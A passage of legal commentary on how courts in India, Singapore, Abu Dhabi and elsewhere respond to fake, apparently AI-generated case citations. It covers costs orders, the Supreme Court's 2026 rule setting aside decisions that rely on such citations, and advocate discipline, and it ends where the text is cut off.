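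Readers can easily miss the change because copies made before the March order still circulate. The PDF of the Bombay High Court judgment on Verdictum's site has a download date of 17 January, two months before the Supreme Court's order. CDJ Law Journal's copy of the judgment also prints paragraph 22 in full, with no note about the removal. SCC Online's case note opens with the sentence about verifying AI research, quoted above the text.

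The July column in the Free Press Journal also quoted that sentence as the High Court's view, without mentioning that the Supreme Court had expunged remarks from its paragraph. The omission is odd because the column quoted the word "menace" from the March order, though the columnist may have seen the word only in a news report or another article. The column also says the bench observed that courts were routinely seeing judgments that "no digital or physical law library could trace", but the March order contains nothing like this.

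An advocate who copied the column's quotation into a filing would be citing a real case and repeating words Justice Sathaye wrote. Looking up the case name, or even reading the whole January judgment, would not reveal the problem. The advocate would also have to check what happened to the judgment afterwards.

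## When a court can make a party or a lawyer pay

Indian civil courts get most of their power to order costs from the Code of Civil Procedure, the 1908 statute that governs ordinary lawsuits. Section 35, the general rule, gives the judge full power to decide who pays, how much and out of what property. The loser normally pays, and a judge who decides otherwise must give written reasons. The section sets no ceiling, but it is subject to court rules, whose fee scales usually come to much less than the winner has spent.

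Section 35A lets a court order a party to compensate the other side for a claim or defence that the party knew to be false or vexatious. The other side must object on that ground, the claim or defence must fail or be dropped at least in part, and the judge must record reasons. The compensation cannot exceed ₹3,000, or the limit of the court's financial jurisdiction if that is lower. The section does not apply to appeals or revisions. The Commercial Courts Act, 2015 removed the ceiling, but only for larger business disputes.

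Section 35B covers delay. If a party to a suit misses a step due at a hearing or obtains an adjournment, the judge can make that party pay what the other side reasonably spent on attending. A party who doesn't pay by the next hearing date cannot continue with the claim or defence.

The Bombay order fits none of these sections well. The ₹50,000 is more than sixteen times the Section 35A ceiling. Section 35B seems to cover the three rounds of argument, but costs under that section reimburse the opponent, and Justice Sathaye sent the money to a staff medical fund. A more likely basis is the wider discretion a High Court has when hearing a writ petition (a common name for a petition under Article 226 or 227 of the Constitution). The law firm Prime Legal's blog post *Bombay HC sets Precedent for AI Misuse in Court Filings, Imposes Costs* lists Article 227 alongside the Code and the High Court's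 own rules, but doesn't explain which of them supports the payment.

In *Ashok Kumar Mittal v. Ram Kumar Gupta* (2009), the Supreme Court noted that costs of ₹50,000 or ₹100,000 were normal only in writ proceedings and public interest cases, and warned against extending that practice to lawsuits under the Code. On that view, the amount the Bombay High Court ordered was ordinary.

The company could have replied that this was a private rent dispute, which reached the High Court as a writ petition only because the rent statute allows no appeal. That argument has some force because section 141 of the Code, which extends its procedures to other civil proceedings, excludes petitions under Article 226 but does not mention Article 227. No court ruled on the argument, because Yasin dropped the challenge to the costs in March.

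The ceiling also limits how far other judges can copy the order. In an ordinary suit, a trial judge can add at most ₹3,000 to the usual costs for a vexatious claim, payable only to the party who objected. Ojasvi called the ₹50,000 in costs a "policy signal" and a blueprint for trial judges across India. Law and Other Things estimates that district courts finally decide more than 85% of litigation, so judges are least able to follow that blueprint in the courts where most cases end.

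### Compensation and deterrence

A judge can base compensation for an opponent on a measurable loss, such as the hours the opponent's lawyers spent looking for a fake case. Payments to a fund, which Indian lawyers often call exemplary costs, have no such basis, so the judge has to choose an amount that seems large enough to discourage a repeat.

Costs orders vary widely in size. Bar and Bench's *Exemplary Costs*, a page of headlines, includes orders of ₹35,000 against a man who sought custody of his niece and ₹100,000 against the Enforcement Directorate, a national financial crime agency. Another Bar and Bench list includes an order of ₹1 million against litigants in Karnataka. The Bombay order of ₹50,000 is modest by comparison, although journalists are more likely to report large orders than small ones.

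It made sense to order payment to a fund for the search for *Jyoti*, because the search took up court time that the public pays for. But Bahry, as well as the public, bore the cost of the repeated hearings, so splitting the sum between Bahry and the fund would have matched the harm better.

### When an advocate has to pay

The Code's three costs sections don't mention advocates, but Section 35 lets a court decide "by whom" costs are payable, and that power is wide enough to include them. The Supreme Court has made advocates pay in cases about absence from court.

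In *Rafiq v. Munshilal* (1981), a High Court had dismissed an appeal because the appellant's advocate did not turn up. The Supreme Court revived the appeal because the client had done everything that could be expected of him, and it ordered the absent advocate to pay costs of ₹200. In *Ramon Services v. Subhash Kapoor* (2000), an advocate had stayed away because of a strike. The judges ordered the client to pay ₹5,000 but allowed it to recover half from the law firm. They would have let it recover the full amount if advocates had been warned of this consequence.

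The same reasoning applies to fake cases, probably with more force, because a client can notice that an advocate has failed to appear, but most clients cannot tell a real citation from an invented one. They hire an advocate partly to do that for them. The argument is weaker when the client supplied the citation and insisted on it, though the advocate still chose to file it.

Indian law has no settled test for how serious the fault must be before a court can make a party or lawyer pay for citing fake cases. *Rafiq* and *Ramon Services* suggest that a clear failure of duty is enough, even without an intention to deceive. Since the 2 July misconduct ruling, which Thyagarajan reported, an advocate can hardly argue that checking was optional.

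The advocate should also have a chance to answer before the court orders them to pay costs personally. Such an order is both a debt and a public criticism of a named professional, so the first question in *Naim*, whether the person had a chance to explain, applies directly. The client may also need a separate hearing, because an advocate who speaks for both has a conflict of interest once the court is deciding which of them should pay.

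News searches found no Indian order from 2025 or 2026 that made an advocate pay costs over a fake case, though an unreported one may exist. The nearest example is *Deepak Raheja*. Legal Service India's *Indiscriminate Use of AI in Legal Submissions* describes an earlier hearing in that case, in December 2025, at which senior counsel apologised and admitted that AI had helped prepare a filing. Thyagarajan reported that the October judgment did not identify the fake decisions or separately find that AI had produced any of them.

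The judges' initial plan to make the clients pay is hard to reconcile with their criticism of the advocate. If he was wrong to put all the blame on the clients, he should have owed some of the costs. The clients may have helped prepare the compilation, but the published account does not explain how the judges divided responsibility.

The Bombay High Court ordered a company without a lawyer to pay. Legal Service India uses that order as its leading Indian example, so it goes too far when it concludes that the lawyer of record is "solely liable" for AI-generated content.

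### How courts in Singapore and Abu Dhabi decided who pays

Singapore's courts have considered these questions in more detail. In *Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul and another v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen*, Assistant Registrar Tan (2025) dealt with a lawyer who had cited one fake case on moneylending. After the opposing lawyer pointed out that they could not find the case, the first lawyer filed amended submissions without permission and described the problem as "typographical errors". Under questioning, he admitted that the case did not exist. He later called it a "placeholder" and accepted that a junior colleague would have used an AI app.

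The assistant registrar applied a three-stage test from *Ridehalgh v Horsefield*, an English decision of 1994:

1. Did the lawyer act improperly, unreasonably or negligently?
2. Did that conduct cause the other side unnecessary costs?
3. Is it just, in all the circumstances, to make the lawyer pay some or all of them?

Negligence is enough at the first stage, so a lawyer who honestly believed the fake case was real can still be liable. At the second stage, there is no basis for a personal costs order if the lawyer finds and corrects the mistake before the other side has spent anything. The third stage depends mainly on fairness and proportion: how central the fake case was, how much trouble it caused and how candid the lawyer was afterwards. Protecting the justice system and deterring others also count, but less.

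The lawyer in *Tajudin* had to pay S$800 to the other side, even though his clients won the application. The fake case concerned a minor point, and the proposition it supported was correct anyway. The assistant registrar heard the lawyers on personal costs before deciding, and the use of AI came out only then. Such a hearing is fairer to the lawyer and gives the court a better account of what happened.

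Mohan (2026) was stricter in *Tan Hai Peng Micheal and another v Tan Cheong Joo and another*. Goh Peck San, who represented the defendants in a dispute over loans, had hired another solicitor, Amarjit Singh Sidhu, to help with closing submissions. The submissions cited two fake cases on who had to prove a central point. One combined a real case name with the citation number of a different case, and the other was entirely invented.

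Goh had not checked either case. Sidhu had read the draft about twice and attributed the citations to a paralegal who had since left. After several letters from the court, neither could confirm whether anyone had used AI. Justice Mohan thought AI use very likely but said it made no difference, because the lawyers had to check every authority wherever it came from.

Both solicitors accepted that they should pay and agreed on S$1,500 in total. The winning side had suggested S$1,500 to S$1,600. Justice Mohan considered these amounts plainly inadequate and ordered each solicitor to pay S$5,000. He refused their request to settle the matter privately. He also did not let Sidhu pay Goh's share, because that would have weakened the deterrent for Goh.

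The judge also protected the clients. Goh had to give them a copy of the judgment, and neither solicitor could charge them for dealing with the fake cases or pass the S$10,000 on to them. That sum was part of the S$180,000 he awarded the winners for the whole litigation, so the clients owed S$170,000 and their lawyers owed the rest. An Indian judge could give the same directions to protect a client.

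The two Singapore decisions are hard to reconcile. In *Tajudin*, the assistant registrar wrote that fixing costs is not a sentencing exercise, and that grave misconduct calls for disciplinary action rather than a larger costs order. Justice Mohan adopted the same principles but set a sum about six times what the winners had asked for, mostly to punish and deter. *Tajudin* separates compensation from punishment more clearly, but Indian judges would probably find Justice Mohan's approach more familiar because they already use costs to deter litigants.

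The largest of the three foreign orders comes from the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial zone with its own English-language courts. Bar and Bench's *Abu Dhabi court slaps ₹63 lakh costs on law firm* reported that Justice Paul Heath ordered MIO Legal Consultants to pay AED 282,508, or about ₹6.3 million by its conversion. In a dispute over an employee's shares, the firm had filed a defence and related applications that ran to hundreds of pages. The other side, Arabyads Holding, had spent a lot of time trying to trace authorities that did not exist or did not support the firm's arguments.

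The firm pleaded time pressure, a lack of resources and unpaid fees. Justice Heath rejected all three, because a lawyer who cannot do the work competently should ask the court for permission to withdraw. Outer Temple Chambers, whose barrister Sajid Suleman acted for Arabyads, quotes him as placing the fault with "the person responsible for conducting the search" rather than with the software.

Shahryar Mazaheri, an Ontario lawyer who represented himself in a challenge to his own suspension, must pay C$31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) said this was the highest such figure in Canada. In Australia, Neilson's *$9k penalty for lawyer's 'unacceptable' use of AI* (2026) reports a personal costs order against a migration lawyer for courtroom conduct that included misusing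 AI.

| Case | Court or country, date | Who pays | Amount | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heart & Soul* | Bombay High Court, January 2026 | The company | ₹50,000, to a staff medical fund | Pressure application and repeated hearings |
| *Deepak Raheja* | Supreme Court of India, October 2026 | Nobody | None, after the judges proposed costs against the clients | Allegedly fake judgments in a compilation |
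| *Tajudin* | Singapore High Court, 2025 | The lawyer | S$800, to the opponent | One fake case and evasive explanations |
| *Tan Hai Peng* | Singapore High Court, March 2026 | Two solicitors | S$5,000 each, to the opponents | Two fake cases on a central point |
| *Arabyads* | Abu Dhabi Global Market, December 2025 | The law firm | AED 282,508, to the opponent | False and misused authorities in the defence documents |
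| *Mazaheri* | Ontario, 2026 | A suspended lawyer representing himself | C$31,150, to the Law Society | Conduct of his motions, made worse by careless AI use |
| Migration case | Australia, 2026 | The lawyer | About A$9,000 | Courtroom conduct, including AI use |

The amounts were set on different bases, so they do not form a scale of penalties. The Abu Dhabi figure is large mainly because the opponent had so much false material to check, while the Bombay figure was not tied to anyone's expenses. The Bombay order is the only one in the table that directed money to a fund.

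### Do costs work?

A court can deal with costs quickly because the judge already knows the case and nobody has to start disciplinary proceedings. In *Tajudin*, the opposing lawyer raised the problem on 18 July 2025, and the assistant registrar heard argument about costs on 31 July. But speed depends on the lawyer's candour. In *Tan Hai Peng*, the winners exposed the fake cases in August 2025, and the costs judgment came only in March 2026, after months of incomplete answers.

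Judges can also match the amount to the conduct. Legal Service India describes *ByoPlanet*, a Florida case in which lawyers who kept misusing AI despite warnings had to pay nearly $86,000. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported a lighter penalty of a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course on using AI in legal work. A referral to a Bar Council puts an advocate's livelihood at risk, which is too harsh for many first mistakes.

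Sums like S$800 are arguably too small to deter a busy lawyer, though publicity makes up for some of this. In *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, a court in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 over six invented citations. According to a Bar and Bench column, the damage to their reputations was worse than the fine. Publicity is less of a deterrent to a litigant like Yasin, who has no legal practice to lose.

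The number of known cases has kept growing despite the penalties. Courtready, a Canadian access-to-justice group, counted seven Canadian decisions in 2024, 87 in 2025 and 74 in the first half of 2026, according to InternetUA's *Канадського адвоката оштрафували на $31 000 через вигадані ШІ судові прецеденти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the Mazaheri case. AFP reported that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin's worldwide database held 1,600 examples from 35 countries. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

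These counts show that penalties at recent levels have not stopped the problem, but they don't prove that costs orders fail to deter. More people use AI each year, and judges and opponents have become better at spotting fake cases, so the totals could rise even if each user were more careful.

The chance of being caught probably matters more than the size of the penalty. A large penalty does little if an overworked trial judge never looks up the citation. In both Singapore cases and in *Arabyads*, the opposing side found the fakes. Ordering payment of the opponent's costs encourages that checking, because the lawyers who do it can expect to recover the expense. A payment to a court fund does not, so Indian judges have good reason to compensate the opponent first and add a deterrent sum only where the conduct calls for one.

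Indian courts also award costs unevenly. Within one year, a film company had to pay, the clients in *Deepak Raheja* avoided costs because of a death, and the customs department in the Quanta Logistics case agreed to reconsider. Bar and Bench's *Madhya Pradesh High Court slams State for citing fictitious case law* reported that the court cautioned the State government against "reckless practices". Law and Other Things calls the Indian response scattered and reactive.

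Justice Mohan answers that there is no tariff because every case depends on its facts. That justifies varying the sum to fit the conduct, but not treating similar conduct differently. A published list of factors like the one in *Tajudin* would help more than a fixed penalty, because advocates could predict the result and a higher court could check it.

The objection that costs orders burden people without lawyers is harder to answer. They account for about 81% of the Canadian decisions in Courtready's count. Many use a chatbot because they cannot afford legal advice, and a sum that a law firm could easily pay could end a poor litigant's case. Legal Service India adds that even many Indian lawyers and trial judges lack access to expensive law journals and databases.

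But a fake case causes the opponent the same loss whoever files it, and an exemption would leave the opponent to bear that loss. Singapore's guide for court users, quoted in *Tajudin*, requires everyone to check but directs people without lawyers to free official websites for judgments and statutes. If a litigant promptly admits a first mistake, a warning and an order to pay the opponent's actual expenses would usually be enough. A deterrent sum is easier to justify against someone who ignored a warning, or who, like Heart & Soul, also took up three judges' time.

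## The Supreme Court's rule on decisions that rely on fake cases

In the Bombay eviction case, the judge searched for a case that turned out to be fake and refused to rely on it. The Supreme Court spent much of 2026 dealing with judges, tribunals and officials who had cited fake cases in their own decisions.

### Four fake cases in a Vijayawada property suit

*Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* began in 2019 as a property suit in Vijayawada, Andhra Pradesh. The trial court appointed an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a site and reports to the judge, to find out whether the disputed property lay within land that one of the defendants had bought. The commissioner reported in July 2025. The defendants asked the court to strike out the report, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and ignored an instruction to bring a surveyor.

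The trial judge refused on 19 August 2025. She reasoned that the report was only one piece of evidence, which the defendants could attack at the trial, and that they had offered no concrete proof of collusion. She cited four judgments that do not exist, with page references to *Supreme Court Cases*, a leading series of law reports. The records of both higher courts date one of them, *Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy*, to 1071, presumably a slip for 1971.

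Accounts differ on where the four cases came from. *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, a LiveLaw report (Shrivastava, 2026), attributed them to a litigant, but the High Court's record shows that the trial judge found them herself. In *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, Justice Tilhari summarised the explanation he had demanded from her. She had used an AI tool for the first time and copied the four references it displayed into her order, believing they were genuine. She looked for them in law reports and official databases only after the High Court's query, and found nothing. Her account is much better evidence than the news report's passing phrase because it was an admission against her own interest.

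Justice Tilhari accepted her explanation and dismissed the defendants' challenge in January 2026. He held that a higher court should overturn an order containing a fake citation only if the judge misstated the law, or if relying on the AI tool led the judge to misapply it. He compared the order with two real Supreme Court decisions on commissioners' reports, *Bandhua Mukti Morcha* and *M.P. Rajya Tilhan Utpadak Sahakari Sangh*, and concluded that she had been right.

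His judgment must also be one of the first to cite the Bombay order, which was then two weeks old. He summarised paragraph 22 in detail, including the tick marks and the company's failure to supply a citation for *Jyoti* or a copy of it. Two months later, the Supreme Court expunged the remarks in that paragraph, but his summary of them remains in the Andhra Pradesh judgment.

The defendants filed a special leave petition in the Supreme Court of India, and on 27 February Justices P.S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe took a much harder line. In a three-page order, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026), they wrote that a decision based on fake judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but "would be a misconduct", and that legal consequences would follow. They barred the trial court from relying on the commissioner's report for the time being, asked for the views of the government's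 two most senior law officers and the Bar Council of India, and appointed a senior advocate, Shyam Divan, to assist them.

The order is less conclusive than it sounds. The judges made it at a first hearing, and the record lists no lawyer for the plaintiffs. They did not explain whose misconduct they meant or which rule it broke. They presumably meant the judge who wrote the decision, since a decision cannot itself commit misconduct, but they announced no action against her. By July the same two judges were using a milder term, "a serious lapse", for judges who rely on fake cases, and "misconduct" for advocates who cite them.

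Shrivastava reported that, at a hearing on 5 May, the judges remarked that people could not rely on AI-generated material and apologise afterwards. They also asked who is responsible when the fake case comes from research on the judge's side. The Attorney General wanted to consult the electronics and IT ministry before giving a view. Divan suggested starting from a white paper on AI by the Supreme Court's research centre. The judges made no formal order and listed the case for 26 May. News searches found no later hearing or final decision.

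### The insolvency case behind the July ruling

Justices Narasimha and Aradhe answered part of their own question on 2 July, in a case about a bank guarantee. The National Company Law Tribunal's *Jammu And Kashmir Bank Limited v. Essel Infraprojects Limited* (2026) describes the background. In December 2013 the bank gave Pan India Utilities a credit line of ₹200 crore (₹2 billion). Essel Infraprojects, from the same business group, guaranteed the loan and mortgaged 196 acres at Gorai in Mumbai. Two court-approved reorganisations in 2014 moved the land to another group company and then to a third, Pan India Infraprojects.

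The borrower admitted in 2019 that it had defaulted, and the bank sought ₹87.43 crore (₹874 million), including interest, from the guarantor, Essel Infraprojects. In November 2023 the bank applied to the NCLT in Mumbai to start insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects. The tribunal admitted the application on 28 August 2024. It appointed an interim resolution professional to run the company in place of its directors, and froze claims against the company.

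Pooja Ramesh Singh, one of the suspended directors, appealed to the NCLAT. She argued that the reorganisations had transferred the company's liabilities elsewhere, and that the bank had given up the guarantee in 2017, when it renewed the loan in a letter that did not mention the guarantee.

The NCLAT dismissed her appeal on 11 September 2025. It gave its own reason, that clause 8 kept the guarantee in force if the guarantor merged with another company, but it also repeated without comment a list of six judgments from the NCLT's order. The Supreme Court issued a stay eleven days later, according to the list of orders on *Essel Infraprojects Limited*, a page kept by India's insolvency regulator, the IBBI.

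Singh's senior advocate in the Supreme Court of India was Madhavi Divan, who had represented Bahry at the Heart & Soul hearing in March. She opened by telling the judges that the six authorities were fake and probably AI-generated. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the judges reported that they had checked all six themselves, and that each one either could not be traced or did not contain the paragraph attributed to it.

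The bank, which had won with the help of these authorities, filed an affidavit stating that its counsel had never cited them and that the NCLT had found them through its own research. The bank had an interest in saying so, but the judgment does not record anyone contradicting it. The judgment also records no explanation from the tribunal members, whereas Justice Tilhari had asked the Vijayawada judge for hers. The judges treated AI as the source, which is very likely, but nobody established who had used which tool.

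The judges noted that the fake cases had "escaped scrutiny" at the NCLAT and pointed out that courts and tribunals trust lawyers to cite real precedents. That trust does not explain what happened here if the bank's affidavit is correct. The NCLAT took the six cases from another tribunal's order, not from an advocate. The judgment's account of Singh's appeal to the NCLAT also mentions no complaint about the citations. It seems that for over a year nobody on either side looked up the cases, or that anyone who did failed to raise the problem.

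On 2 July the judges set aside the decisions of both tribunals and restored the bank's application. They expressed no opinion on whether the guarantee still bound the company. They asked the NCLT to decide that question afresh, preferably within two weeks, and told both sides to leave things as they were in the meantime.

### What paragraphs 7 and 17 say

In paragraph 7 of the July judgment, Justices Narasimha and Aradhe declared that a decision relying on fake AI-generated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether that material affected the outcome directly or indirectly. A higher court must set the decision aside if the judge's reasoning drew on even "an iota" of such material. In paragraph 17, they applied this rule to any court or "adjudicating authority" and called such decisions a subversion of the rule of law.

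The safer reading is that the order stands until a higher court removes it. Taken literally, "no decision" means that the order never had any legal effect and people could ignore it. But the judges also wrote that such decisions "are to be set aside", which would be unnecessary if they had no effect to begin with. A taxpayer who spotted a fake citation and stopped obeying the order would be taking a serious risk.

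The judges wrote that a higher court must set aside a decision that relies on fake cases "at the earliest", but they did not say whether someone can still challenge it after the deadline for an appeal has passed. If "no decision" is meant literally, an order from years ago could still be challenged. If it means only that the loser has a ground of appeal that is certain to succeed, the ordinary deadlines should apply.

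The rule also applies only to material that someone presents as a court precedent, so it does not stop a judge from using AI to organise papers or summarise evidence. The Supreme Court of India wrote with some admiration about Garfield Law, a British firm built around AI, which had won a county court claim for an unpaid fee. The firm's regulator approved it in 2025 after checking, among other things, that its system could not propose case law.

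The judges' reasons were mostly about the character of judging. They wrote that the ability to tell truth from falsehood comes from disciplined practice, and that people who get used to delegating their thinking will lose it. They compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, because the damage is invisible until it is too late. They acknowledged that court rulings alone would not solve the problem, which also needed public policy and enforceable rules.

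This explains why the judges wanted a strict rule, but not why correct decisions must be set aside along with incorrect ones. The best argument for doing so is that nobody can tell from a judgment how much each authority influenced the judge, and the judge may not know either. Courts treat bias similarly. If a judge had money at stake in a case, a higher court sets the decision aside without asking whether it was right. A litigant who learns that a tribunal relied on made-up precedents has a comparable reason to wonder how carefully it read the evidence.

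### What the second hearing changed

The NCLT missed the two-week target and gave its new decision on 24 August, 53 days after the Supreme Court's ruling. The members, Vinay Goel and Charanjeet Singh Gulati, treated the dispute as a single question, whether Essel Infraprojects was still liable under the 2013 guarantee, and decided that it was. Insolvency Tracker's *NCLT go-ahead to insolvency process against Subhash Chandra firm Essel Infraprojects* reported that they admitted the bank's application, appointed an interim resolution professional and froze claims against the company, as the tribunal had done two years earlier.

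Their reasons resembled the NCLAT's. The guarantee was independent of the mortgage, it was to last until the borrower had repaid the loan, and a merger would not end it. The 2014 reorganisation did not specifically transfer it. The 2017 letter asked Pan India Infraprojects for a further guarantee, but that did not release Essel Infraprojects from its existing one. The tribunal could therefore have reached the same conclusion without the fake cases.

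Singh and the company lost again, but the rehearing gave them more time. The company had been protected from the bank's insolvency application since the stay in September 2025. Most of that delay cannot be attributed to the rule, since Singh could have taken the same arguments about the guarantee to the Supreme Court even if every citation had been real. The rehearing itself added less than two months.

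The company also argued that the bank had changed the terms of the security without its consent, which can release a guarantor. It cited *Bhagyalaxmi Co-operative Bank*, a 2026 Supreme Court decision issued after the first hearing. It accused the bank of inconsistency, saying that in the insolvency of Pan India Infraprojects, the bank had argued that the firm had taken Essel Infraprojects' place under both the mortgage and the guarantee. The bank also had new material, a January 2026 NCLT order that it said had already decided the point in its favour.

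The result was unfair to the bank, which bore the consequences of the tribunal's mistake. The bank said, and no one contradicted, that it had cited none of the fake cases. Yet it had to argue the application a second time, and the July judgment awarded it no costs. The same treatment could seriously harm a larger or more urgent claim. Delay matters in insolvency because a failing company's assets often lose value during litigation.

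A higher court could spare the innocent side another hearing by discarding the reasoning that relied on fake cases and deciding the dispute itself. Both sides had addressed the Supreme Court of India on the merits, if only briefly, and the main question was how to read a few documents. Sending the case back made sense if the judges wanted the tribunal to examine the facts properly for the first time. But where the facts are clear and the fake cases concern only a point of law, a fresh ruling by the higher court would protect the integrity of the process just as well.

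### Would a harmless fake citation undo a correct ruling?

As paragraph 7 is worded, a decision cannot stand if a fake case entered the decision-making process, even if a higher court is certain that the result was right. This would apply even if a judge correctly stated a basic rule, for which dozens of real authorities exist, and cited one fake case for it.

Justice Tilhari would have upheld the decision. His approach avoids repeating a hearing that will end the same way, and it fits the usual practice on appeal. Under section 99 of the Code of Civil Procedure, appeal courts may not reverse a decree because of an error that affects neither the merits nor the court's jurisdiction. The February order in *Usha Rani* offers a way around this rule, because a rule about harmless errors does not apply if reliance on a fake case "is not an error". But this argument depends on what the court calls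 the reliance, and the judges did not mention section 99 in February or in July.

The problem with Justice Tilhari's approach is that it requires little of the judge who made the mistake. The appeal court does the missing research, and the litigants, who were entitled to a properly reasoned decision the first time, get one only if they can afford to challenge the first decision. He did list the harms of fake cases, including lost court time, damage to the judges whose names appear on invented opinions, and distrust of the courts, but he responded with a warning to trial judges to be careful.

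The July judgment does not discuss his reasoning or mention *Usha Rani*, although the petition challenging his decision was before the same two judges. That is a weakness, because he had made a considered judicial argument for the opposite rule. The facts of the July case also did not require the judges to go as far as an "iota", since the NCLT had used six bad authorities on the very question that decided the case. A later court could therefore hold that the wider statement was unnecessary and does not bind it. High Courts are unlikely to do so, because they generally follow even the Supreme Court's passing remarks when it has plainly thought about them.

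*Usha Rani* is the obvious test of the wider statement. The four fake cases there supported an uncontroversial proposition, and the High Court found real decisions that support much the same one. If the Supreme Court applies its July rule, the trial court will have to reconsider an objection it will probably reject again, in a suit that is already seven years old. The defendants would gain little, because they can challenge the commissioner's report at trial anyway.

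The rule also needs to allow for typing mistakes. The new NCLT order records the bank as relying on *Himachal Pradesh Financial Corporation v. Pawna Corporation*, at "(2015) 5 SCC 6/7", which looks like a misprint for page 617. A misprint like this is not a hallucination, and it misleads no one for long if the reference still leads to a real judgment with the right content. One of the six authorities in the July case also had a wrong reference to a real judgment, but the NCLT had quoted a paragraph that the judgment does not contain.

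A strict rule is justified when a judge or tribunal relied on fake cases for a point that mattered to the result, as the NCLT did. Justice Tilhari's test is better for a stray fake citation on an undisputed point, as long as the higher court says openly what went wrong and replaces the fake authority with a real one.

### Tax and customs orders

Like judges, officials in India's tax and customs departments decide cases by hearing the person concerned and applying the law, and they can impose very large sums. The Bombay High Court dealt with fake cases in such an official's order before the Supreme Court had any rule on them. In *KMG Wires v. National Faceless Assessment Centre*, decided in October 2025, it set aside an income-tax assessment because the assessing officer had relied on three decisions that did not exist. The judges told officials with such powers to cross-check AI output. The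 officer had also overlooked a supplier's reply to a tax notice, so the assessment was vulnerable even without the fake cases.

The Supreme Court extended its July rule to officials on 2 September. In October 2025, a customs officer in Surat had imposed a penalty of just over ₹425 crore on Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown to pay a lower tariff. The Gujarat High Court dismissed Gadiya's appeal in January. In *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, Datta (2026) wrote for a two-judge bench that had checked each authority the officer cited. Some did not exist or had fake citations, and others were real but did not support the propositions the officer drew from them.

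Justice Datta quoted paragraph 7 of the July judgment in full and held that the dubious material was "fatal" to the penalty. He did not consider whether Gadiya had misdeclared the diamonds. He set aside the penalty and the High Court's decision, ordered a fresh decision by a different officer of the same rank, and left it to the first officer's superiors to decide whether to take action against that officer. In July the Supreme Court had not specified who should sit in the NCLT. Requiring a different officer is better, because an official who has already decided a case using invented law may find it hard to start again with an open mind.

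Justice Datta's treatment of the real judgments the officer cited could widen the rule considerably. He wrote that the officer's misuse of them appeared to be an AI hallucination. But people also misread judgments, and lawyers often disagree about what a decision stands for. If every misreading counts as a hallucination, an "iota" of ordinary legal error would be enough to cancel a decision. Justice Datta did not need to go that far, since the officer had also cited judgments that did not exist. Later courts would do well to treat a misreading as an ordinary mistake unless it attributes words to a judgment that do not appear there.

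The government's lawyer did not contest the point, so nobody argued before Datta that the rule should stop at courts and tribunals. There is still a good case for applying it to officials, and in one respect it is fairer there than between private litigants. When the State imposes a penalty based on fake cases, the State itself has to redo the work, and no innocent opponent is kept waiting as the bank was. The person facing the penalty does get a second chance, but Gadiya may still have to pay the full sum.

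The Bombay High Court's *Quanta Logistics* order adds less to the law than its headline suggests. The customs commissioner signed the order against the company on 11 August, 40 days after the Supreme Court declared zero tolerance. Joshi reported that the company relied on the *Gadiya* decision in the High Court and argued that the commissioner had used AI without any independent application of mind. Indian courts accepted that objection against careless officials long before chatbots existed. Justices M.S. Karnik and Sandesh Patil quashed the commissioner's order with the department's consent. They therefore did not need to decide how far the July rule reaches, but the case shows that the rule can help a company settle quickly.

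In both *Gadiya* and the NCLT case, a first appeal failed to overturn the decision that relied on fake cases, and in *Usha Rani* the High Court knew about the fake cases but still upheld the order. The losing parties' lawyers found the fake cases. The strict rule encourages lawyers to look for them, because finding one can now win an appeal. It will probably also encourage some lawyers with no other argument to search a sound judgment for a faulty reference.

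### How the January case differs

The Heart & Soul judgment mentions a fake case, *Jyoti*, but the judgment is not at risk under the July rule because Justice Sathaye gave *Jyoti* no weight in deciding the eviction. The table compares his decision with the others.

| Case | Who introduced the fake cases | Did the decision-maker rely on them? | What happened to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *KMG Wires* | Tax officer | Yes | Bombay High Court set it aside |
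| *Usha Rani* | Trial judge, using an AI tool | Yes | High Court upheld it; Supreme Court petition pending when last reported |
| *Pooja Ramesh Singh* | NCLT, according to the bank | Yes | Supreme Court set it aside; NCLT reached the same result again |
| *Gadiya* | Customs officer | Yes | Supreme Court set it aside and required a different officer |
| *Quanta Logistics* | Customs commissioner | Yes | Bombay High Court quashed it by consent |
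| *Heart & Soul* | The losing company, which later denied it | No | Eviction and costs stand |

In the July judgment, the judges declared zero tolerance for anyone on the bench who might "cite, refer to, or rely on" fake material. The only sensible reading is that this means using such material to support a decision, which is what the rest of that paragraph of the judgment is about. The words "refer to" could cause confusion because Justice Sathaye referred to *Jyoti*, as did Justice Tilhari when he described the Bombay case, but a judge has to name a fake case in order to reject it.

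Otherwise a litigant could cite a fake case, lose, and then have the judgment cancelled because the judge had mentioned that case. The problem would be harder if the judge copied the loser's fake case into the judgment to support some neutral proposition, without realising it was fake. The July rule has no exception for this. A court should probably still refuse to help the litigant who supplied the case, since people normally can't benefit from their own wrongdoing.

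The rule would have mattered in the eviction case only if Justice Sathaye had relied on *Jyoti* and let the company keep the flat. Bahry could then have objected to the fake case, and after July he would not have needed to prove that it had changed the result.

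## Professional discipline for advocates who cite fake cases

Setting aside a decision corrects the result but does not penalise the person who supplied the fake cases. If that person is an advocate, a judge can order them to pay costs personally or refer them to a State Bar Council. Justice Sathaye warned of such a referral in January.

Judges cannot suspend the advocate themselves. The Supreme Court barred V.C. Mishra from practice for three years in 1995 for contempt of court, but five judges rejected that approach in *Supreme Court Bar Association v. Union of India* (1998) and held that the power to suspend an advocate for professional misconduct belongs to the Bar Councils. The Supreme Court of India (2026) repeated the point on 7 July in a case about a bankers' blacklist, describing the councils' jurisdiction over misconduct as exclusive.

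### What a referral starts

*The Advocates Act, 1961* sets out the procedure, mainly in section 35:

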